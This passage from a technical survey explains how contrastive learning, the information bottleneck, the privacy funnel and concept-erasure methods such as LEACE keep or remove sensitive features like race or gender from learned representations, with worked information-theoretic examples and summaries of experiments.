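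Now suppose the alterations randomise S instead, replacing it with a new coin flip in each view. Keeping this bit neither raises nor lowers the objective, so an encoder that copies all three bits still reaches the maximum if the critic ignores the third. When the developer later gives that encoder an unaltered photograph, the third bit is the real S, and leakage is the full 1 bit.

To suppress S, training needs some further pressure, such as limited capacity. If the code can hold only two bits, copying S displaces Y or N and lowers the objective by one bit. Another source of pressure is a loss that compares the two codes directly, for instance by the angle between them. Keeping a random bit would make the two codes of the same image differ, which would raise the loss.

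Even then, an encoder that drops S but keeps Y still partly reveals S in case B, because the two are correlated. The alteration also has to be thorough. If it flips S in only 10% of views, two views of an image agree on S 82% of the time, and encoding S still adds 0.32 bits to the objective.

The choice of negatives also matters, because S cannot help to pick out the right candidate if all the candidates have the same value of S. When van den Oord and colleagues took negatives from the same speaker, accuracy on speech sounds rose from 64.6% to 65.5%. Their comparison measured speech sounds, so it doesn't establish whether the speaker became harder to identify. The method also requires the developer to know S for every training example. Tschannen and colleagues show that InfoNCE may no longer be a lower bound on mutual information when the negatives are not drawn independently.

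*What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2020) proposes the InfoMin principle, which says that the best views share everything the task needs and as little else as possible. In one experiment, the two views were patches of the same picture. As the researchers moved the patches apart in steps, accuracy on two image classification tasks rose, peaked at a distance of 128 pixels, and then fell. Presumably, patches close together share irrelevant texture, while patches far apart share too little of the object. To apply the principle, the developer must know the task. Its proof also assumes that the encoder keeps only what the views share, which InfoNCE alone does not ensure.

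Infomax can also lose features that nobody meant to suppress if its objective compares the wrong variables. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) studied agents that learn to choose actions from rewards. They proved that a representation keeps enough information for the best behaviour under any reward if it maximises the information that the current state and action share with the next state. Leaving the action out of the objective removes this guarantee. In a four-state example, a representation that was optimal for the objective without actions merged two states that required different actions, and the agent earned half the reward it could have.

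### Colour in SimCLR

SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, allows a more direct test of whether randomising a feature suppresses it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a batch of images, 4,096 by default, and make two views of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring.
2. Pass every view through a large network, the encoder, to get a vector h.
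3. Pass h through a small extra network, the projection head, to get a shorter vector z.
4. Score pairs of views by the cosine of the angle between their z vectors, and train with InfoNCE to match each view with its partner among the other 8,191 views.
5. Throw away the projection head and use h as the representation.

The default ceiling is therefore about 13 bits. The loss compares the z vectors directly, so it penalises any feature of z that varies between views of the same image, but the developer keeps h rather than z.

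To find out what difference this makes, Chen and colleagues trained small neural networks to detect which alteration an image had undergone, some from h and others from the head's output. Pretraining had applied each of these alterations at random. The table gives the networks' accuracy in percent.

| What to detect | Guessing | From h | From the head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80 | 99.3 | 97.4 |
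| Rotation (four angles) | 25 | 67.6 | 25.6 |
| Added noise or none | 50 | 99.5 | 59.6 |
| Edge filter or none | 50 | 96.6 | 56.3 |

The head removed almost every detectable trace of rotation, but rotation remained readable in h. By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 67.6% means that h carries at least 0.58 of the 2 bits of information about rotation. Even after the head, it was easy to detect whether an image was in colour. So a developer who randomises a feature and then uses h, as SimCLR prescribes, shouldn't assume that the feature is gone. Using the head's output would suppress more, but it lowers accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, by more than ten percentage points.

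Race would be harder to randomise than rotation. Colour distortion changes the apparent skin tone in a photograph but not the shape of the face. To randomise race, a developer would need a tool that changes a person's apparent race while preserving whatever the task requires.

### Easy features can crowd out others

Chen and colleagues distorted colour for a different reason, which was to stop networks from matching views by colour alone. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and a histogram of those colours is enough to tell photographs apart, so a network could solve the matching task by comparing histograms and learn little about the objects. When the views were altered in only one way, their networks could match them almost perfectly but still produced poor representations.

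The ceiling on InfoNCE helps explain how this could happen. Suppose the views share many independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and N = 256. The first feature an encoder learns lowers the best possible loss by almost 1 bit. Once it has learned 16, few wrong candidates match by chance, and the best possible loss is 0.004 bits. A seventeenth feature can lower it by only about 0.002 bits, although it would add a full bit to the infomax objective. The optimal encoder keeps all 17, but a real training run may never learn the last one. With SimCLR's 8,191 candidates, the seventeenth feature can lower the loss by about 0.06 bits, so larger batches weaken the effect.

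Chen and colleagues call the colour shortcut a conjecture, and their results fit it. When they raised colour distortion from one-eighth to full strength, the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while that of a network trained on labels fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. Colour distortion gives 56.3% accuracy when combined with cropping, but only 18.8% alone. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) tries to explain these figures. In its simplified model, colour distortion brings different images of the same class closer together, but much less effectively when a view shows several kinds of object at once.

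If S, the feature a developer wants to hide, is hard to detect, the network may learn easier features instead, but a larger batch could remove this protection. If S is easy to detect, the network may use it as a shortcut. Skin tone, for example, is part of a face's colour histogram, and a developer who removes that cue may push the network to learn the shape of the face instead, which can also reveal race.

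### When information and usefulness come apart

This account assumes that contrastive training approximately maximises information. Tschannen and colleagues tested that assumption on images of handwritten digits, using the top and bottom halves of each image as the two views. They measured how useful the top half's code was by training a linear classifier to identify the digit from it. A linear classifier trained on the raw pixels scores about 85%.

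In the first experiment, the network was invertible whatever its weights, so the true mutual information between the two codes never changed. InfoNCE training still raised both the estimate of that information and the classifier's accuracy, so the gain in accuracy could not have come from increased information. The researchers then trained an encoder of the same design to make the digit as hard as possible for a linear classifier to read. The classifier became less accurate on the code than on raw pixels, although the code kept all the information in the image. If the digit had been a sensitive feature, a developer relying on a linear probe might have wrongly thought this encoder leaked less than the raw image.

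The next experiment used a network that could discard information but started out copying its input almost perfectly. Identical random noise was added to both halves of each image, so an infomax encoder ought to keep the noise as shared information. During training, the network became steadily harder to invert, apparently because it was shrinking part of the noise. This is the paper's most direct evidence against the idea that these methods retain whatever the views share.

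In further experiments by Tschannen and colleagues, a more powerful critic gave a tighter bound on mutual information but a worse representation, barely better than raw pixels. They also trained two types of encoder to reach the same estimated information. A convolutional network, which detects the same local patterns all over an image, clearly beat a plain one, although both reached about 94% accuracy when trained on labels. They suggest that InfoNCE may succeed because it pulls the codes of matching views together and pushes others apart, as older methods for learning distances between images did.

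These results weaken the claim that infomax causes retention in trained networks, but they don't refute it. The proofs that unconstrained infomax retains features and that an optimal two-view encoder keeps every preserved feature still hold. Real training stops short of those optima, in ways that depend on the critic and the architecture. The experiments also used only small images of digits, and measured only how well a linear classifier could predict a desired label from the code. They did not test whether an unwanted feature stayed in the code.

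More recent work supports the view that better estimates of information do not make these representations more useful. Ryu and colleagues changed the InfoNCE loss to include the option that none of the candidates is the match. On test problems where the true mutual information ranged from 2 to 10 bits, the corrected loss gave the most accurate estimates of those they compared. They then trained encoders with both losses on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A linear classifier scored 65.98% with the original loss and 65.74% with the corrected one.

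## The information bottleneck and the features it drops

Infomax and the contrastive methods used in its place keep information regardless of its intended use. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) used speech as an example to argue for discarding most of that information. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so someone who wants only the words can discard nearly everything else. Identifying the speaker requires keeping different parts of the signal. The recording alone doesn't determine which parts matter, so they used a second variable, the task label Y, to determine what to keep.

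Their objective is to choose the encoder that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

Each bit of information that the representation Z contains about the input X adds 1 to the information bottleneck loss, and each bit it contains about Y subtracts β. At β = 0, the best encoder maps all inputs to a single point. As β grows, predicting Y matters more and Z can become more detailed.

In the three-bit example, where X consists of the label Y, the sensitive feature S and the wallpaper N, a constant code scores 0 and a code that copies Y scores 1 − β (lower is better). Adding S or N to the copy of Y raises the score, because Y is already known. So the constant code is best when β is below 1, and copying Y is best when β is above 1. This holds both in case A, where S and Y are independent, and in case B, where they agree 90% of the time.

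Tishby and colleagues also derived a condition that the best encoder must satisfy:

p(z|x) = p(z) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)]) / K(x,β).

D is the **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence**, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are equal. K makes the probabilities add up to 1. The input x appears in the exponent only through p(y|x), the probability of each label given that input. Two photographs with the same label probabilities therefore get the same codes with the same probabilities, and the bottleneck loses whatever distinguished them, whether or not it was sensitive.

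### Training a bottleneck in a neural network

Solving that condition directly is practical only in special cases, such as small discrete problems. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both information terms with bounds that a neural network can be trained on. For each training example:

1. The encoder reads the input and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of the K numbers in the code.
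2. The program draws random noise ε from a standard Gaussian and sets z = μ + σε. Training can then adjust μ and σ, because the randomness comes from outside the network.
3. A decoder predicts the label from z and incurs a log-loss, −log q(y|z).
4. A penalty measures the KL divergence between the encoder's Gaussian for this input and a fixed reference, usually a standard Gaussian.
5. Training lowers the log-loss plus β times the penalty, averaged over the examples.

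As with a probe, H(Y) minus the average log-loss is a lower bound on I(Z;Y). The mutual information I(X;Z) is the average KL divergence between the encoder's distribution for one input and the distribution of codes over all inputs. Nobody can compute the second distribution for photographs, but replacing it with any fixed reference distribution cannot decrease the average. The average penalty uses such a reference, so it is an upper bound on I(X;Z).

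In the version by Alemi and colleagues, β multiplies the penalty on information, whereas in the original it multiplies the reward for prediction. A larger β therefore means more compression in their version, and a weight of 0.001 there corresponds to β = 1,000 in the original. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) lists several versions of the objective and notes this swap.

On images of handwritten digits, a network with a code of 256 numbers and a penalty weight of 0.001 misclassified 1.13% of test images, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. Errors rose sharply once the weight passed about 0.01, where the code held less than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits about the image, too few to distinguish ten digits. The best results came when the penalty measured between 10 and 100 bits.

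By the data processing inequality, I(Z;S) ≤ I(X;Z) for every feature S, so the average penalty is also an upper limit on leakage. This is useful to a developer worried about leakage, because probes give only lower limits. But an upper limit of 10 bits doesn't help with a yes-or-no feature, which can leak at most 1 bit.

### Features unrelated to the task

Alemi and colleagues point out that their method can discover irrelevant parts of the input by itself, whereas the earlier variational fair autoencoder requires the user to name the parts to ignore. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, prove when this automatic removal works. They call a feature a **nuisance** if it affects the input X but is independent of the task label Y. A representation Z is **sufficient** if it keeps all the information X has about Y, so that I(Z;Y) =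 I(X;Y). A sufficient representation is **minimal** if no other sufficient representation keeps less information about X.

Let S be a nuisance. The encoder has access to Y and S only through X, so by the data processing inequality

I(Z;Y,S) ≤ I(X;Z).

The information that Z has about the pair splits into two parts:

I(Z;Y,S) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y|S).

Because S and Y are independent, knowing S leaves the uncertainty about Y unchanged, so H(Y|S) = H(Y). Knowing S as well as Z can only lower what uncertainty remains, so H(Y|Z,S) ≤ H(Y|Z). Subtracting gives I(Z;Y|S) ≥ I(Z;Y). Putting the three lines together,

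I(Z;S) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y).

The right-hand side is the number of bits the code holds beyond those needed for the label. If the input determines the label, a code that copies Y has I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) = H(Y), so the right-hand side is zero. Leakage is then zero for every feature independent of Y, including features nobody has identified, whereas unconstrained infomax keeps all of these features.

Achille and Soatto also prove a partial converse. If the input determines the label, there is always some nuisance about which the code leaks exactly the excess. But that nuisance need not be S. In case A, a code that copies Y and N has an excess of 1 bit but leaks nothing about S.

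Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, uses this excess as a training target. It equals I(X;Z|Y), the information the code holds about the input for someone who already knows the label. Fischer minimises

I(X;Z|Y) − γ I(Z;Y),

which is the original bottleneck with γ = β − 1. The practical difference lies in the penalty. Suppose the code is a single number, close to +2 for one label and close to −2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It carries almost exactly 1 bit, but the method of Alemi and colleagues charges 3.34 bits for it, because the standard Gaussian is a poor description of the codes. Fischer's method learns a separate reference distribution for each label. Here those references could match the codes perfectly, and the charge would be zero.

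That makes the penalty much more useful as a certificate. If it averages 0.1 bits on representative data, the code leaks at most 0.1 bits about any feature independent of the label. In Fischer's ideal, the code holds all the information the input has about the label and nothing else. This is fully attainable only when the input determines the label. Many image datasets come close to meeting that condition, because each picture has a single recorded label.

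Automatic removal has some experimental support. Achille and Soatto trained a network to predict 40 attributes of celebrity faces while limiting the information in its weights, and trained a second network to draw faces from the representation. With more compression, the drawings kept the person's sex, hair colour and expression but had new backgrounds and hairstyles. The features that survived were ones the first network was trained to predict, which fits the theory. However, the drawings are weak evidence of complete removal, since the second network might not draw everything the representation contains.

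In *Variational Leakage* (2021), Atashin, Gündüz and colleagues measured leakage more directly, in a setting where the developer doesn't know which feature the attacker wants. They coloured handwritten digits red, green or blue at random, trained a variational bottleneck to recognise the digit, and trained an attacker to read the colour from the code. Stronger compression reduced what the code revealed about colour, and the network could still recognise digits as accurately as before. In a second experiment, the task and the hidden attribute were correlated, as with gender and heavy makeup in celebrity photographs. Compression again reduced leakage, and a shorter code reduced it further. They also suspect that tasks with more classes leak more, because their labels divide the inputs more finely.

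### Features correlated with the task

Compression can't remove the part of a feature that the label itself reveals. The proof begins from the same split. The information Z has about Y cannot exceed what it has about Y and S together, so

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y|S).

Processing X into Z cannot add information about Y, even for someone who knows S, so I(Z;Y|S) ≤ I(X;Y|S). Rearranging,

I(Z;S) ≥ I(Z;Y) − I(X;Y|S).

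The last term is the information the input gives about the label once the sensitive feature is known. A code that contains more information about the label than this must also contain some information about the sensitive feature.

In the three-bit example, let Z = Y. In case A, I(X;Y|S) is 1 bit, so the lower limit on leakage is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the actual leakage is also zero. In case B, someone who knows S has only 0.469 bits left to learn about Y, so the code must leak at least 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. It leaks exactly that much, and anyone who reads the code can guess S correctly 90% of the time. The code is as small as a perfect predictor of Y can be, and every value of β above 1 gives the same leakage. When β is below 1, the code becomes constant and carries no information about either S or Y.

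The two results also combine. For any feature S, correlated or not,

I(Z;S) ≤ I(S;Y) + I(X;Z|Y),

where I(S;Y) is what the label reveals and I(X;Z|Y) is the excess that Fischer's method penalises. A bottleneck can drive the excess down, but the other term is a property of the data. Lowering leakage further requires giving up some of the task, which a developer can do by adding a penalty on S to the bottleneck.

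### When the input leaves the label uncertain

The most favourable results above require the input to determine the label. If a photograph only makes one label more likely than another, a sufficient representation has to record each label's probability, and those probabilities can reveal a feature that is independent of the label.

Suppose a camera captures light skin well and dark skin poorly. Let S be a fair bit for skin tone, independent of Y, and let the photograph contain S and a clue to Y. The clue is always right for light skin and right 80% of the time for dark skin. The four possible photographs then give Y = 1 a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1. Because these probabilities all differ, a sufficient representation must distinguish all four photographs, so it reveals the full bit about skin tone. The confidence of the prediction is enough to recover that bit, since it is 100% for light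 skin and 80% for dark skin.

The developer could keep only the clue. Every best guess about Y would stay the same, and leakage would fall to zero. But the confidence attached to each guess would be less accurate, because I(Z;Y) would drop from 0.639 bits to 0.531. Of these two codes, the one that keeps skin tone scores better on the bottleneck objective once β exceeds about 9. So a lower β does keep S from leaking here, unlike in the three-bit example.

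The problem is worse when S is correlated with Y. Suppose instead that the clue is wrong 20% of the time for everyone, while S agrees with Y 90% of the time, so S is better evidence than the clue. The four photographs again give four different probabilities, so a sufficient representation keeps all of S and leaks 1 bit instead of 0.531. The best guess of the label from this representation is always the value of S.

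### Least-privilege learning

Some researchers have proposed that the representations people send to an outside company should contain only what the task needs. This goal borrows the principle of least privilege from computer security, under which a program gets only the access its job requires. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) formally defined the goal in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* and proved that it often conflicts with usefulness.

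They accept that a useful service reveals the label, and with it anything that can be inferred from the label. They call this the **fundamental leakage**. What they limit is the attacker's additional gain:

log₂ ( chance of guessing S from Z and Y / chance of guessing S from Y alone ).

A representation satisfies the principle with parameter γ if this gain is at most γ for every attribute S. An attribute can be any function of the input and label, even a partly random one. In case B, a representation that copies Y satisfies the principle with γ = 0, although S can then be guessed correctly 90% of the time.

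Their main theorem assumes a strictly positive posterior, which means that every label has some chance of being right for every input. Under that assumption, any representation that satisfies the principle with parameter γ carries at most γ bits about the label. In particular, only a representation that ignores its input achieves γ = 0.

The proof uses a known formula. If the attacker doesn't have the label, the largest gain over all possible attributes is

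log₂ Σ_z max_x p(z|x).

If the attacker learns that Y = y, the maximum runs only over inputs that could have had label y. But by assumption, every input could have had any label, so learning Y rules out no inputs and the formula gives the same number as before. That number is at least I(Z;Y), which proves the theorem.

If Y is a function of X, learning the label rules out some inputs, and Z = Y satisfies the principle perfectly. Stadler and colleagues consider the positive-posterior assumption realistic for subjective labels, such as whether someone is smiling, and for labels that contain errors.

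The theorem shows that *some* attribute leaks, but it may not be the one a developer wants to hide, and it may be very artificial. Suppose the input is one fair bit, the label agrees with it 99% of the time, and the code copies the input. The code carries 0.92 bits about the label, so some attribute must give a gain of at least 0.92 bits. One such attribute equals 100 whenever the input and label disagree, and is otherwise a random whole number from 1 to 99. Someone who knows only the label can guess the attribute correctly 1% of the time. Someone who also has the code can see whether the input and label disagree, which doubles their chance to 2%, a gain of 1 bit.

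Nobody would call that attribute sensitive. The gain would still be 1 bit if the label were wrong only once in a million inputs and the attribute had a million values, so that the chance of guessing it rose from one in a million to two in a million. Mutual information is much smaller for the same code. If someone already knows the label, the code adds at most 0.08 bits about any attribute when the label is wrong 1% of the time, and at most about 0.00002 bits when it is wrong once in a million.

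The experiments are more worrying than the theorem because an attacker gained a lot on attributes people might care about. Stadler and colleagues used 13,143 face photographs and 12 attributes with subjective labels. They trained a network to predict one attribute at a time, gave the attacker its last-layer activations and the true label, and measured how much better the attacker could guess the other attributes. In all 12 tasks, the attacker's gain on at least one other attribute exceeded the network's improvement on its own task over always guessing the most common answer. A network trained to detect smiling made it easier to infer whether a person was white, and one trained to detect oval faces revealed a lot about gender.

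Fundamental leakage appeared in the same data because the labels "attractive" and "male" had a correlation of −0.31. Someone who agreed to reveal only the first label would also reveal something about their gender.

Next, for each task, the researchers trained the network to hide the attribute that had leaked most. That attribute then leaked less, but another leaked more, and in every case the attacker's gain on some attribute still exceeded the network's gain on its task. The researchers call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. On census records, with income as the task and a different hiding method, the attacker's gain still exceeded the network's for two of the four attributes tested (age, education, race and sex). The same pattern appeared in more than five million hospital records, even though no hiding method was used.

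These results show that when labels are uncertain, a developer can't promise to hide everything except the task. Hiding a specific feature, such as race, may still be possible. The earlier inequality, I(Z;S) ≥ I(Z;Y) − I(X;Y|S), limits how well it can be hidden, and that limit depends on how the feature relates to the label.

### Does ordinary training compress by itself?

Most networks are trained with an ordinary prediction loss and no information penalty. If this training compressed representations anyway, it would tend to remove nuisances. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported such compression in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They trained 50 small networks from different random starting weights and estimated how much information each layer held about the input and about the label. Information about the label rose during an initial fitting phase, and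 information about the input then fell during a much longer compression phase. When the networks were trained on only 5% of the possible inputs, compression also removed information about the label.

Achille and Soatto offer a possible explanation. They argue that the usual training algorithm limits how much information the weights hold about the training data. They also prove that, in a model with noisy weights, this limits the information in the activations.

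Other groups could not reproduce the pattern consistently. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026), Saxe and colleagues found in 2018 that the compression phase was absent in networks using ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. A year later, Gabrié and colleagues found that compression could occur even with ReLU if the input contained information irrelevant to the task.

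A deeper objection is that the estimates may not measure lost information. In a network without noise, the true mutual information between a continuous input and a layer is typically infinite, so it can't decline gradually. Researchers get finite numbers by, for example, dividing each unit's range into bins and counting how often each bin is occupied. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) summarises a 2018 argument by Goldfeld and colleagues that such estimates can track how tightly the activations cluster instead of how much information is lost. For instance, if a layer's activations all shrink to a hundredth of their size, they may all fall into one bin and the estimate would drop to zero, even though an attacker could multiply them by a hundred and read the sensitive feature as before.

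The dispute continues. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) still accepts the two phases and compares their timing with that of other sudden changes during training. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) lists the difficulty of estimation and the lack of compression in some networks as unresolved problems. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines the objective and finds clear compression when networks learn simple mathematical functions. For larger image networks, however, the results depended on the estimator, and with one of the two estimators neither the old nor the new objective gave an interpretable pattern.

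The cleanest recent test avoids the estimation problem by using networks whose units output only 0 or 1. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, note that the information such a layer holds about the input is finite and equals the entropy of its activations. They also worked out how wide a layer can be before the estimate fails, which is about ten units with 10,000 test images. In wider layers, nearly every image produces its own activation pattern, so the estimate approaches log₂ of the number of images regardless of the network. Several earlier studies used layers beyond this limit.

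Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks on four datasets and measured only layers narrow enough for the measurements to be trusted. In a large majority of the experiments, information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. But the peak often came in the first round of training, with no initial rise, so this was not quite the two-phase pattern reported in 2017. More compressed networks were not consistently more accurate on new data. In one network trained on handwritten digits, the representation ended with only slightly more than 3.32 bits, the minimum needed to identify ten equally common digits. If that representation also identifies the digit almost perfectly, the inequality of Achille and Soatto implies that it holds almost no information about anything independent of the digit. However, the layer had only ten binary units and is much simpler than a modern image encoder.

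For large networks, Spiridonov and colleagues asked an easier question, how well a linear decoder can reconstruct the small patch of input that each unit in a layer reads. In seven of the nine image networks they tested, the share of variance the decoder could recover fell from nearly 100% in the first layer that combines neighbouring positions to between 10% and 40% in the last such layer. Much of this apparent compression comes from the design, because a layer with few outputs has to lose something even if its weights are random. Compared with random weights, trained weights raised recoverability in some networks and lowered it in others. The measure covers one layer at a time and depends on the decoder, so it can't show how much information a whole network loses about its original input. The results do suggest that training doesn't cause every loss a developer finds in a deep network.

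Ordinary training can compress a representation, but nobody has shown that it reliably produces a minimal sufficient one. Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier clearly did not learn one, because its last layer revealed race, which is so weakly related to gender that a minimal sufficient representation would have dropped nearly all trace of it.

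## Keeping everything except one named feature

A minimal representation suits a developer who knows the task. A company that sells text representations may not know what its customers will want to predict, and compressing for one task would make the product useless for others. Such a developer wants infomax with one exception, which the **privacy funnel** expresses as

maximise I(X;Z) subject to I(Z;S) ≤ ε,

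where ε is the leakage the developer will accept, in bits.

Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues introduced the objective in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (2014) for people who disclose data in return for a service. Someone might share movie ratings to get recommendations without wanting to reveal a political preference. Their formulation is the other way round, minimising leakage while keeping a set amount of information about X, but both forms describe the same trade-off.

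They also justified using mutual information to measure leakage. If an attacker's loss from a bad guess about S is never larger than L, seeing Z lowers the attacker's average loss by at most 2√2·L·√I(Z;S), with information in nats. Because of the square root, small leaks matter more than they seem to. If S is a fair bit and the leakage is only 0.014 bits (0.01 nats), the attacker's accuracy could rise by up to 28 percentage points under this bound. Fano's inequality gives a tighter limit of 7 points, which is still a lot for such a small leak.

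### The opposite of the bottleneck

The information bottleneck can also be written as minimising I(X;Z) while keeping I(Z;Y) above a threshold. Makhdoumi and colleagues call the privacy funnel the opposite problem, because it keeps much of the information about the input and little about the second variable.

In *Bottleneck Problems*, Asoodeh and Calmon (2020) show the relation between the bottleneck and the funnel geometrically. For a given second variable, they plot every possible encoder as a point whose horizontal position is its information about X and whose vertical position is its information about that variable. The points fill a convex region, with the best bottleneck encoders along its upper edge and the best funnel encoders along its lower edge.

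Neither problem is convex, because a mixture of two allowed encoders may not be allowed. If X is a fair bit, copying it and flipping it each keep 1 bit, but an encoder that chooses between them by a hidden fair coin toss keeps nothing. Tishby and colleagues' procedure for the bottleneck repeatedly updates the encoder to satisfy their condition for the best one. Solutions to the funnel satisfy the same condition, so the procedure isn't guaranteed to find one when applied to the funnel and may reach a solution to the bottleneck instead.

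Makhdoumi and colleagues therefore designed a greedy method. It starts with a separate code for every input. At each step it merges the two codes that will remove the most information about S while keeping enough information about X, and it stops when no allowed merger is left. Each step is the best one available, but the final encoder may not be the best overall. They tried the method on US census records, releasing an altered version of each person's age, gender and education while hiding age and income. They also ran a version that keeps as much information about S as possible, to show how much an encoder built without regard for S could leak while keeping the same amount of information about X.

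For a database of many independent records, the best bottleneck applies the best single-record encoder to each one. Asoodeh and Calmon note that this approach is not always best for the funnel, where an encoder that processes the records together may leak less in total.

### The price of full removal

The cost of removing S follows from splitting the information that Z has about X and S together in two ways:

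I(Z;X) + I(Z;S|X) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;X|S).

The encoder has access to S only through X, so I(Z;S|X) = 0. The last term cannot exceed H(X|S), the uncertainty about the input that remains for someone who knows S. Therefore

I(X;Z) ≤ I(Z;S) + H(X|S).

With zero leakage, the representation can keep at most H(X|S) bits, which is I(X;S) bits less than unconstrained infomax keeps. It reaches this limit only if Z and S together determine X.

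A feature with four values can account for at most 2 bits of the information in a photograph, which may contain thousands. But the feature may be entangled with something the developer needs, so removing one could also remove some of the other.

Now let ε(u) be the least leakage possible when the representation keeps u bits about X. Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, prove that

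max{0, u − H(X|S)} ≤ ε(u) ≤ u·I(S;X)/H(X).

The lower bound is a rearrangement of the previous inequality. For the upper bound, consider an encoder that releases X with probability u/H(X) and otherwise outputs a blank. It keeps u bits on average and leaks a fraction u/H(X) of I(S;X), so the best encoder leaks no more than this.

An encoder can reach the lower bound if X consists of S and a separate part W that is independent of S. Releasing only W keeps H(X|S) bits about X and leaks nothing about S. Each further bit kept about X leaks one bit about S. If X is a function of S, no encoder can leak less than the upper bound. For instance, if S is a person's full address and X is their postcode, every bit kept about the postcode is also a bit about the address.

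An encoder that leaks nothing about S sometimes has to discard all information about X. Each possible input has a list of probabilities, one for each value of S. Calmon and colleagues prove that an encoder can keep some information about X without leaking any about S exactly when these lists are linearly dependent. They always are if X has more possible values than S, as with photographs and race, but not if X is a single bit correlated with S. In the proof, they give each input a weight so that the weights average to zero for every value of S, then release the result of a coin toss whose bias depends on the input's weight. The coin lands heads half the time for every value of S, so the result reveals a little about X but nothing about S.

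Adding noise is usually a poor substitute. Asoodeh and Calmon work out the case where X and S are single Gaussian variables and the encoder can only add Gaussian noise to X. If X and S have a correlation of 0.8, noise that leaves 1 bit of information about X also leaves 0.47 bits about S. Leakage reaches zero only when the encoder's output contains no information about X.

### The three-bit example

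In case A, the task label Y, the sensitive feature S and the wallpaper N are independent fair bits, so H(X|S) = 2 bits. The code Z = (Y, N) keeps 2 bits, including all of Y, and carries no information about S.

However, another code does equally well on the funnel objective. Let Y xor S be the bit that is 1 when Y and S differ and 0 when they agree. The code (N, Y xor S) also keeps 2 bits and leaks nothing about S, but on its own it also carries no information about Y. The funnel objective has no term for the task, so optimizing it may produce this code instead of the useful one.

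In case B, S equals Y 90% of the time and H(X|S) falls to 1.469 bits. The table compares four codes.

| Code | Bits kept about X | Leakage about S | Best accuracy on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y, S and N | 2.469 | 1 | 100% |
| S and N | 2 | 1 | 90% |
| Y and N | 2 | 0.531 | 100% |
| N and Y xor S | 1.469 | 0 | 50% |

The last code reaches the limit for zero leakage. Its extra bit records whether Y and S differ, which happens 10% of the time whatever the value of S, so the bit reveals nothing about S. Someone who already knows S can use the bit to work out Y. Without S, the bit reveals nothing about Y, so the code that keeps the most information is useless for the task.

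An encoder can do slightly better on the task without leaking S if it copies N and adds noise to Y. When Y and S differ, it copies Y. When they agree, it copies Y with probability 5/9 and otherwise flips it. The output is independent of S, and its version of Y is correct 60% of the time. But the encoder keeps only 1.108 bits about X, so it scores worse on the funnel objective. A developer who needs Y would have to include Y in the objective.

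The code (Y, N) also lies on the lower bound, since 2 − 1.469 = 0.531. A developer who set ε at 0.531 bits could therefore keep the task intact. A bottleneck that copies only Y leaks the same amount, so keeping the wallpaper as well does not increase the leakage.

Zero leakage doesn't protect S from someone with a second source of information, and Calmon and colleagues assume the recipient has none. For example, anyone who already knows Y could recover S exactly from the last code in the table.

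### Removing a feature from a finished representation

Developers often start from a representation that someone else trained. **Concept erasure** edits such a representation to remove S while changing it as little as possible. Here X is the original vector, Z is the edited one, and the objective is again the privacy funnel.

The simplest methods protect only against linear classifiers. One is iterative null-space projection, the repeated deletion of directions that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT. If w is the vector of weights of a linear classifier that predicts S, each step replaces every representation x with

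x′ = x − w(wᵀx)/(wᵀw).

That classifier then gives every input the same score, and the next step targets a newly trained one.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), the method that failed to hide gender in the face templates from a neural network, replaces this loop with a single formula. It requires the representation to have zero covariance with the label, which means that every group has the same average vector. A linear classifier's average score is then also the same in every group. The usual training losses are convex, so replacing a group's scores with their average never raises the loss. A constant guess is therefore at least as good as any linear classifier.

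*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes the edit as

x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (x − μ).

Here μ is the mean of the representations, Σ is their covariance matrix, and the plus sign marks an inverse that ignores directions with no variance. Read from right to left, the formula centres the vector and rescales it so that every direction has equal variance. The projection P then picks out the part along directions where the group averages differ. Finally, the formula undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result from x. Of all edits of this linear form that make the group averages equal, LEACE moves the vectors the least in mean squared distance.

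If the developer knows S for every input, Belrose and colleagues have an even simpler version. It subtracts whatever a linear regression on S predicts. For a two-valued feature, this shifts both groups to the same average.

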